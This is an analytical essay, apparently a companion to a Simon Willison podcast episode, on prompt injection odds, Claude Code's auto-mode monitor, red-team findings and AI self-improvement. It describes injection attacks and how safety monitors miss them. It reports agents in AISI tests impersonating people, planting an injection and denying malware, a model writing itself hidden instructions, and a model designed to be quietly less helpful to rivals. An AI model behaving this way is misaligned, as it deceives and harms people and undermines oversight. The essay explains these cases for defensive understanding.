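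If a defence stops 97% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 5% chance of stopping 100 in a row (0.97^100). An attacker who makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. With only 23 attempts, the chance is slightly above 50%.

| Share of attempts stopped | At least one of 100 gets through | At least one of 10,000 gets through |
|---|---|---|
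| 97% | 95% | almost certain |
| 99% | 63% | almost certain |
| 99.9% | 10% | almost certain |
| 99.99% | 1% | 63% |

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a criminal could easily make 10,000 attempts, and a single one that gets through may be enough to steal everything. A 97% success rate would be fine for many jobs other than blocking attacks. If an agent fails to fix a bug, for example, the user notices and asks again.

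Real attempts aren't independent, however. An agent that ignores an email once will probably ignore the same email the next hundred times, so the table overstates the risk if attackers only repeat themselves, and understates it if they learn from each failure and change their approach.

### The Challenger forecast

Willison expected prompt injection to cause a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown damage after earlier flights, but managers came to accept it because those flights had ended safely. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the disaster, called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation breaks its own safety rules without an accident and gradually stops seeing the practice as dangerous.

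The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025. Companies let AI models take actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies supervise the models less. Rehberger warns that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

In April, Willison told Rachitsky, "We've been using these systems in increasingly unsafe ways", according to the transcript on Personal Learnings. One of his examples was OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people connect to their own accounts. Its first line of code was written on 25 November 2025, and by April hundreds of thousands of people had set it up, even though setup took some effort and, in Willison's view, meant overlooking its security problems.

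Willison has relaxed his own habits too. In December 2025, when he first had any success letting an agent control his web browser, he watched it "like a hawk". By May he was putting code into production without anyone having read it.

In August 2025, Willison linked to an interview in which he had forecast a major breach within six months. He then predicted a Challenger disaster in coding agent security for 2026. In May 2026, he called Gemini Spark, Google's newly announced personal agent, a possible "top candidate" for the disaster if Google hadn't made the agent secure enough. In November, the episode index in Willison's post referred to the predicted disaster as "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen".

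The closest thing to it in Willison's posts this year is an attack on Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers had an AI sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan found that an outsider could use the title of a report to make the AI run commands, and then steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The developers didn't act on Khan's warning quickly enough, and an anonymous attacker published a version that only installed OpenClaw on users' machines. The attacker could have used the same access to install something much more harmful.

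The forecast's failure doesn't show that agents are safe, and Rehberger warns against this kind of inference. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight carried the same risk, those 24 flights could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 12%.

The lack of a disaster with agents is somewhat better evidence, because many more people use them and criminals have a strong motive to attack them. But criminals may have found easier ways to steal, and a company might not notice or report a theft by its own agent. Evidence that serious attacks fail would better support Willison's change of mind.

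### Auto mode

In June, Willison wrote about a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval put secrets on an OpenClaw assistant and invited people to extract them by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules, such as never revealing passwords because of an email's contents. Willison said the result matched what he had been seeing, and that AI companies' efforts to train models against injection appeared to be working. He still advised against using an agent anywhere that an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

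In July, Boris Cherny called the new Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". In August, Anthropic made a much bigger claim about auto mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automated checks.

Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March. Until then, users who were tired of approving each action could turn off the requests with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the conversation before each action to check that the action matches the user's request. By default, it lets the agent delete files it is working on and install software the project already lists as necessary. It normally blocks actions such as running code from an unfamiliar website or erasing a project's shared history. It is also meant to block anything that seems to result from hostile text in a file or web page.

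In March, Willison was unconvinced by defences that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning they can give different answers to the same question. Anthropic became confident enough in auto mode to make it the default for most subscribers from 14 August, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes the announcement's comparison of auto mode with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and approved or refused its requests. At one point, a clearly dangerous command replaced a normal request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

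Willison readily believes that auto mode is better than repeated requests for approval, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps soon stop reading. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But the comparison mainly shows how poorly human approval worked as a safeguard. Auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, and the test covered dangerous actions whether or not an attacker had caused them.

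A prompt injection must fool the agent's own model and then the model that checks its actions. If the first model resists 97% of attempts and the second catches 89% of the rest, about 0.3% succeed (0.03 × 0.11). This assumes that the two models fail independently, but both are language models, so the same trick could well fool them both.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents against prompt injection itself. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

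This is an excellent result, but the true success rate may not be zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, they would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of such attacks succeed (3 divided by 720). But the ten runs of each scenario are probably very similar, so a model that resists the first will usually resist the other nine. Counting only the 72 different scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

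Neither limit is low enough to meet the standard Willison set in April. If 0.4% of attempts succeeded, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about a third of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but 720 attempts are too few to show it. Anthropic would need nearly 6,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a one in 20 chance of getting through. Irarrázaval's challenge reached that number, but many of its participants probably tried similar things, and he was testing a different model and agent.

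Either limit also applies only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs tried. On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, Rehberger reported that attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode had success rates of up to 80% in a small sample. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

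*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger ran each version of the attack five times, and each succeeded three or four times. Five runs are far too few to tell whether the true rate is 40% or 90%, but they are enough to rule out bad luck, because an attack that works 4% of the time would succeed in at least three of five runs in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Rehberger had found a kind of attack that the 72 scenarios didn't represent.

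Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker. This may be how he can take Rehberger's result seriously and still think prompt injection may be solved. But the distinction won't matter much to a user whose computer runs an attacker's code.

Willison had wanted more independent confirmation in August. He also worried about malicious software packages that look like a normal part of a project's setup, and couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against them. He and Rehberger recommend running agents in a sandbox that restricts which files and servers they can reach, and keeping passwords and keys out of it. A sandbox limits what an attacker gains, however they mislead the agent.

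### Is the flaw built in?

Many security specialists think better training and checks can't remove the underlying problem. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). TWiT's *Tokens in the Stream* (2026), the podcast episode with Gibson's explanation, describes the threat as unsolved and possibly unsolvable.

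The most detailed support comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison summarised in June. The researchers studied how models distinguish their own text from other people's. The labels around a piece of text should determine this, but they found that its style has more influence on models. If an outsider's text resembles a model's private reasoning, the model tends to treat it as its own.

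To test this, the researchers reworded attacks to keep their meaning but no longer sound like the model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, though a person would hardly notice the change in wording. The researchers expect defence to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models really learn to recognise who is speaking. One of the models they discuss is gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, so the percentages may not apply to Fable 5 or Opus 5.

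Models can also write unwanted instructions for themselves. An agent whose conversation gets too long writes a summary and continues from that. In September, OpenAI reported that a model in training had added instructions to its summary that said it was free of the roles that "bind other chatbots" and should value art and the natural world. The model then went back to updating a web service and never mentioned the instructions. OpenAI saw no effect on its behaviour. It said that this happened extremely rarely, and in a separate training run from the one that produced the final model.

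These arguments show that nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every attack, but they don't rule out successful attacks becoming very rare. hiblick points out that people have the same basic weakness, since a caller who claims to be a senior manager can talk an employee into almost anything. Companies can't make their employees impossible to deceive, so they limit what each employee can do. For example, a bank can require a second signature on large transfers so that deceiving one clerk isn't enough. hiblick recommends limiting AI in the same way through capability-based security, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires.

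Rare failures are more dangerous in agents than in people, because millions of people use identical copies of the same model. A trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but someone who finds a reliable attack on a model can use it against every copy until the AI company responds.

Progress also varies a lot between products. In July, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy had discovered. Instructions hidden in one document could make Copilot copy them into another document, from which they could spread again. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published, but still had none that covered every version of the attack.

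"Solved" is therefore too strong if it means that a hotel can safely give an agent all three parts of the trifecta. The evidence better supports the claim that the best agents now resist the usual attacks nearly every time. That may be good enough for an engineer who runs one in a sandbox, but Willison's April arithmetic still applies, because only the percentage of attacks resisted has improved.

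### Agents that attack by accident

The episode also covers attacks by AI agents. Willison's index includes the entry "OpenAI accidentally hacking Hugging Face". OpenAI has published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which Rachitsky links to in the show notes.

In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how dangerous AI models are, reported an accident of its own. Willison began his post about it with "It happened again." Between 25 and 28 July, the institute had given agents two hacking exercises. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Most of the 19 instances involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

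In the most serious case, an agent seems to have mistaken a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It tried to get the project to accept malicious code, and created a second account that posed as another person and vouched for the change. It wrote to the maintainers under invented names. It also left a prompt injection in a bug report, aimed at other coding agents. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

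AISI had switched off the models' safety filters, as it does for these tests, and had given the agents internet access. Willison was surprised that it hadn't restricted their connections, but not that they had attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI had given the agents their goal, and no attacker had hijacked them. They pursued it with the persistence that makes Fable-class models useful. The agent that built its own screenshot tool to fix Willison's scrollbar showed similar persistence, but its goal was harmless and it had the owner's permission to use the machine.

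This is a different problem from prompt injection, and a model could have it even if it never followed injected instructions. A sandbox helps with both. In August, Willison wrote that models' skill at getting through firewalls had made him more determined to run agents without access to data or tools they could use to do harm.

### Attackers with agents

Criminals and spies can also give agents harmful goals on purpose. In April, Willison told Rachitsky that coding agents had become credible security researchers over the previous three to six months. His example was Anthropic's work with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Anthropic's security team verified every flaw its models found before reporting it. Other people were wasting open-source maintainers' time with convincing but unchecked reports written by ChatGPT. The ability to find flaws is just as useful to attackers, who don't need to write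 good reports.

Agents can also search for flaws much more widely and for much longer than a person could. An old server that a company had failed to update might once have gone unnoticed for years because nobody had time to look for it. An agent can check thousands of companies for such servers and repeat the search the next day.

Defenders can use the same tools. hiblick, who used to work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects thousands of easily found bugs to be fixed, making the internet safer. hiblick was writing six weeks into "Black October", security people's name for a flood of flaws discovered by AI.

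This depends on the fixes reaching the devices that need them. The episode's index lists "The million fridges problem" between the Hugging Face incident and prompt injection, which probably refers to internet-connected household devices with poor security. A company can fix its website once for everybody, but it has to update every fridge that has a flaw. If 95% of a million fridges get the update, 50,000 remain open to attack. Many owners won't know that a fridge needs security updates, and some manufacturers will stop providing them long before the fridge stops working.

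## AI that helps build AI, and the predictions for 2027

Three entries near the end of Willison's index are about the future: "Predictions for 2027: speed", "Recursive self-improvement is already happening" and "Agents don't have agency". The second is a change of tone for him. In June, he thought a policy Anthropic had justified by the danger of recursive self-improvement sounded "pretty science-fiction". In September, after OpenAI published two pieces on the subject in one day, he joked that recursive self-improvement was the company's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, the grand goal AI companies used to talk about.

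### Three things people call recursive self-improvement

On his blog, Willison defines recursive self-improvement as "when AI systems help train their successors". Other people use the term for much more than that, so it helps to name three situations separately:

- AI-written code: a company trains its next model with software that AI wrote, and people decide what the software should do.
- AI-run research: AI designs experiments, runs them and interprets the results, while people choose the questions.
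- A closed loop: AI designs and trains its successor without people, and each generation works faster than the one before.

AI-written code is enough to meet Willison's definition, but the closed loop is what people fear. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's September post, describes the fear of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly advance beyond humanity's ability to control them.

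Even a closed loop would not necessarily speed up. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build, and each model makes the work on the next one 1.5 times as fast. The next model takes 8 months, the one after that 5.3, then 3.6, and all later generations arrive within three years of starting work on the first. But people usually find the easy improvements first. If each generation is also 1.5 times as hard to build as the last, each one still takes 12 months. If each is twice as hard, the next takes 16 months and the one after it 21. Evidence that AI helps build AI therefore can't show that progress will accelerate unless we also know how quickly the work is getting harder.

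Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has achieved full recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described it as neither here yet nor inevitable. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

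### Moving Claude to AMD's chips

Willison has cited evidence from a video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing. He quoted the video on his blog five days before he recorded the episode, in a post filed under recursive self-improvement, and Rachitsky links to the video in the show notes. In it, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says the company began working with AMD's chips this year. He says adding a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but this time Claude Mythos got Claude running in three days, "with basically no human intervention", and wrote or adapted almost all of the kernels.

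A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. To run fast, it has to be tailored to the chip. Say a kernel works through the grids in square tiles 128 numbers wide. At two bytes a number, each tile takes up 32 kilobytes, and the kernel needs two at once, or 64 kilobytes of the fast memory next to the processors. If a new chip has only 48 kilobytes of that memory, the programmer has to use smaller tiles, which changes how often the chip fetches data and how the work is divided among its processors. Most AI companies wrote their kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own chips, so switching to another supplier means redoing a lot of this work.

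The work is tedious for people but suits an agent well, because the old kernel already gives the right answers. The agent can run both versions on the same numbers, compare the results, time the new one, change something and try again. Each round may take only seconds, and nobody has to judge whether the result is good. In *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents*, Bronsdon (2026) interviews AMD's Anush Elangovan about agents that measure where a program spends its time, adjust the kernels and keep searching for faster versions.

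The results don't match exactly, though, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, since each addition rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 gives 101. A new chip may well add numbers in a different order, so engineers have to decide how large a difference they will accept. If they allow too much, a real mistake can get through. Willison mentions that Anthropic has had trouble of this general kind before, with bugs that affected only the copies of Claude running on Google's chips.

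The three days also covered less work than Brown's words suggest. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026), that was the time needed to get prompt processing to a useful speed for one model on one AMD chip, the MI355X. Prompt processing is the stage in which a model reads its input, before it generates an answer. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) gives the previous onboarding time as up to 12 months. If those months covered every stage of running a model, the comparison overstates how much time Mythos saved.

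Training on AMD's chips is a bigger job, since thousands of them have to exchange results and stay synchronized. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 58 authors, describes how Meta designed its systems to do this. Anthropic already ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it also had working kernels to copy from and years of experience porting them, which a newcomer would lack.

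In the AMD port, an AI did difficult engineering that gives its maker more chips to use, and some of these may free up other chips for training. That is impressive, but it isn't an AI training its successor. The share of Anthropic's own code that Claude writes is more direct evidence for Willison's claim.

### AI-written code at Anthropic and OpenAI

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have also said 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The two figures could both be right, because the 80% includes only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than 20%.

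OpenAI has published no comparable percentage. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that individual engineers at both companies no longer wrote any code themselves, but that doesn't show whether their colleagues did. OpenAI instead measures agents' work in time. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Until June, agents had done less total work than people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

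Most of that spending appeared suddenly in late July. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI had just given its staff the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers used the new model to work on its successors as soon as they could, weeks before its public release.

This evidence supports the claim that AI-written code is helping to build the next models, but it doesn't show how much faster they arrive. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps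 them.

### AI-run research

There is some evidence for AI-run research too. In April, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong one would get 80% right after training on correct answers, the aim is to train the strong model using only the weak one's answers and get as close to 80% as possible. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. AI agents closed 97% of it, which would be 79.4%.

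However, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear target, as in the AMD port. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Still, they came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is more than writing code to someone else's specification.

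OpenAI's records suggest that most research isn't done this way yet. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. The company says people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

### What could slow the loop

Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to ordinary programming. Suppose testing an idea takes ten working days: four to write the code, one to decide what to try, and five to run the experiment. If an agent writes the code 20 times as fast, the test still takes 6.2 days. If AI also made the decision instantly, it would take 5.2. Almost all of the remaining time is spent running the experiment, which is limited by chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.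 Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents alone don't explain the record.

Anthropic's reply is that AI can reduce the computing an experiment needs. In the investor video, Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less computing. A multiplier of 4 reduces the computing needed from 100 units to 25. In the ten-day example, it would cut the experiment from 5 days to 1.25 and the total to about 2.5. Multipliers also combine, so 4 and 1.5 together make 6. Brown expects that Claude will find them entirely by itself as Anthropic approaches recursive self-improvement.

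Claude has become very good at a small version of this task. With each new model, Anthropic supplies code that trains a tiny AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Code that experts have tuned for years has much less room for improvement. A better program also can't build a chip factory or a power station, and Anthropic accepts that either could become the limit.

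Reviewing code is another bottleneck. Anthropic found that once it was producing more code, people could not review it fast enough. Claude now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Research judgement may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So models can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions, but following their suggestions would also mean abandoning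 many good ones.

Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because great ideas come years apart and most progress is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This is a reasonable case for faster progress with people in charge, but not for a closed loop, which would require AI to make the choices too.

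People can also slow the work deliberately. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it restricted work on Astra again, and the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. But researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using more computing power on other models. To slow its research as a whole, a company would have to limit the chips, or at least everything researchers can do with them.

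There is also the question of who gets to use the best model. In June, Anthropic designed Fable 5 to be quietly less helpful to people developing rival frontier models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of requests. It backed down after researchers objected. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quoted, suggested the reverse: the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", but it wouldn't, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. (Howard doesn't want a slowdown anyway, and was arguing that Anthropic's position was inconsistent.)

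### "Predictions for 2027: speed"

Willison gives his prediction for 2027 as a single word, which could refer to how fast models respond or how fast they improve. Response speed seems more likely, because the next entry in the index already covers AI improving AI, and he has long been interested in fast models. His blog has a category called "Making LLMs fast", and in one post there he timed a Google model at 500 tokens a second or more. But the two entries are only three minutes apart in the recording, and he may have moved from one kind of speed to the other.

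Anthropic and OpenAI already sell faster responses through the "fast modes" they introduced in early 2026, which Goedecke compares in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*. Anthropic's raised Claude Opus 4.6 from about 65 tokens a second to 170. OpenAI's produced more than 1,000, but with a smaller and noticeably less capable model. A prediction about speed would be most interesting if it meant the best models would run at the higher rate.

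The table shows how this would affect a hypothetical job in which an agent generates 60,000 tokens and its tests take five minutes to run.

| Tokens per second | Time spent generating | Total with tests |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15.4 minutes | 20.4 minutes |
| 170 | 5.9 minutes | 10.9 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 30 seconds | 5.5 minutes |

Increasing the model's speed from 65 to 2,000 tokens a second makes it about 31 times as fast, but the job finishes only 3.7 times as fast because the tests now take up nearly all of the time. Engineers would have good reason to focus on speeding up the tests.

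They might also stop running four agents at once. People do that largely because each agent keeps them waiting, and if the wait is short enough, they can give one problem their full attention again. That could be a relief to anyone as tired as Willison was in April, or it could make things worse by removing the pauses between decisions. Alderson, in *What happens when coding agents stop feeling like dialup*, tried a tool that ran at about 2,000 tokens a second and found that the person quickly became the bottleneck and was tempted to accept everything, "which leads to terrible results". A better use of the speed would be to have the agent make several attempts, or have a second model check each one, before anyone looks at the results.

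Faster improvement would have nearly the opposite effect on the work. At the current pace, METR's time horizon would reach roughly 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to two, it would reach about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Engineers would then hand over much larger jobs and hear back less often, and a misunderstanding at the start would waste far more work. Their sense of what an agent can do would also be outdated within weeks.

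### Whether agents have agency

"Agents don't have agency" repeats Willison's argument from April that AI can never decide for itself what is worth doing, because it lacks human motivations. The mysterious beep is a good example. The agents found it with great ingenuity, but they only had a reason to look because it annoyed Willison.

The opposing view is that pursuing a goal through many steps is enough for agency. Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and his definition doesn't require the goal to be the agent's own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. The easiest way to predict what Fable 5 will do about a stray scrollbar is to assume that it wants the scrollbar gone. Willison also calls the model "relentlessly proactive", which would imply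 plenty of agency if said of a person.

Much of this is a dispute about the word "agency". One side reserves it for a person's reasons for starting something, and the other uses it for what happens after the start. Both sides can agree that Willison set the goal, and that Fable 5 has no rent to pay and no home town to make a game about. They can also agree that Fable 5 chose to build a screenshot tool nobody had asked for and kept going until it had fixed the problem.

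Willison's claim that AI can never have agency isn't only about how we define the word, though, and his reason, that AI lacks human motivations, is weak. A dog lacks them too, but it decides for itself when to dig in the garden. To support his claim, he would need to explain why only human motives count, or why a machine could never have motives of another kind.

AI may not need motives to choose good goals. A chess program picks excellent moves without caring whether it wins. Agents made many of the design decisions in Willison's games, and made them much better in October than in August. If models learn to pick promising experiments in the same way, a company could have AI improve AI without human direction, even if the AI has no motives. AI's lack of human motives is therefore little protection for engineers who expect to keep the job of deciding what to build.

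Lacking motives would not make an agent safe either. It would have made no difference to the open-source maintainers in the AI Security Institute's accident whether the agent that targeted them had motives. But it does matter for deciding whom to blame. If an agent has no agency of its own, the people who gave it the goal and the internet connection are responsible for what it did, just as Willison thinks engineers are responsible for the code their agents write.
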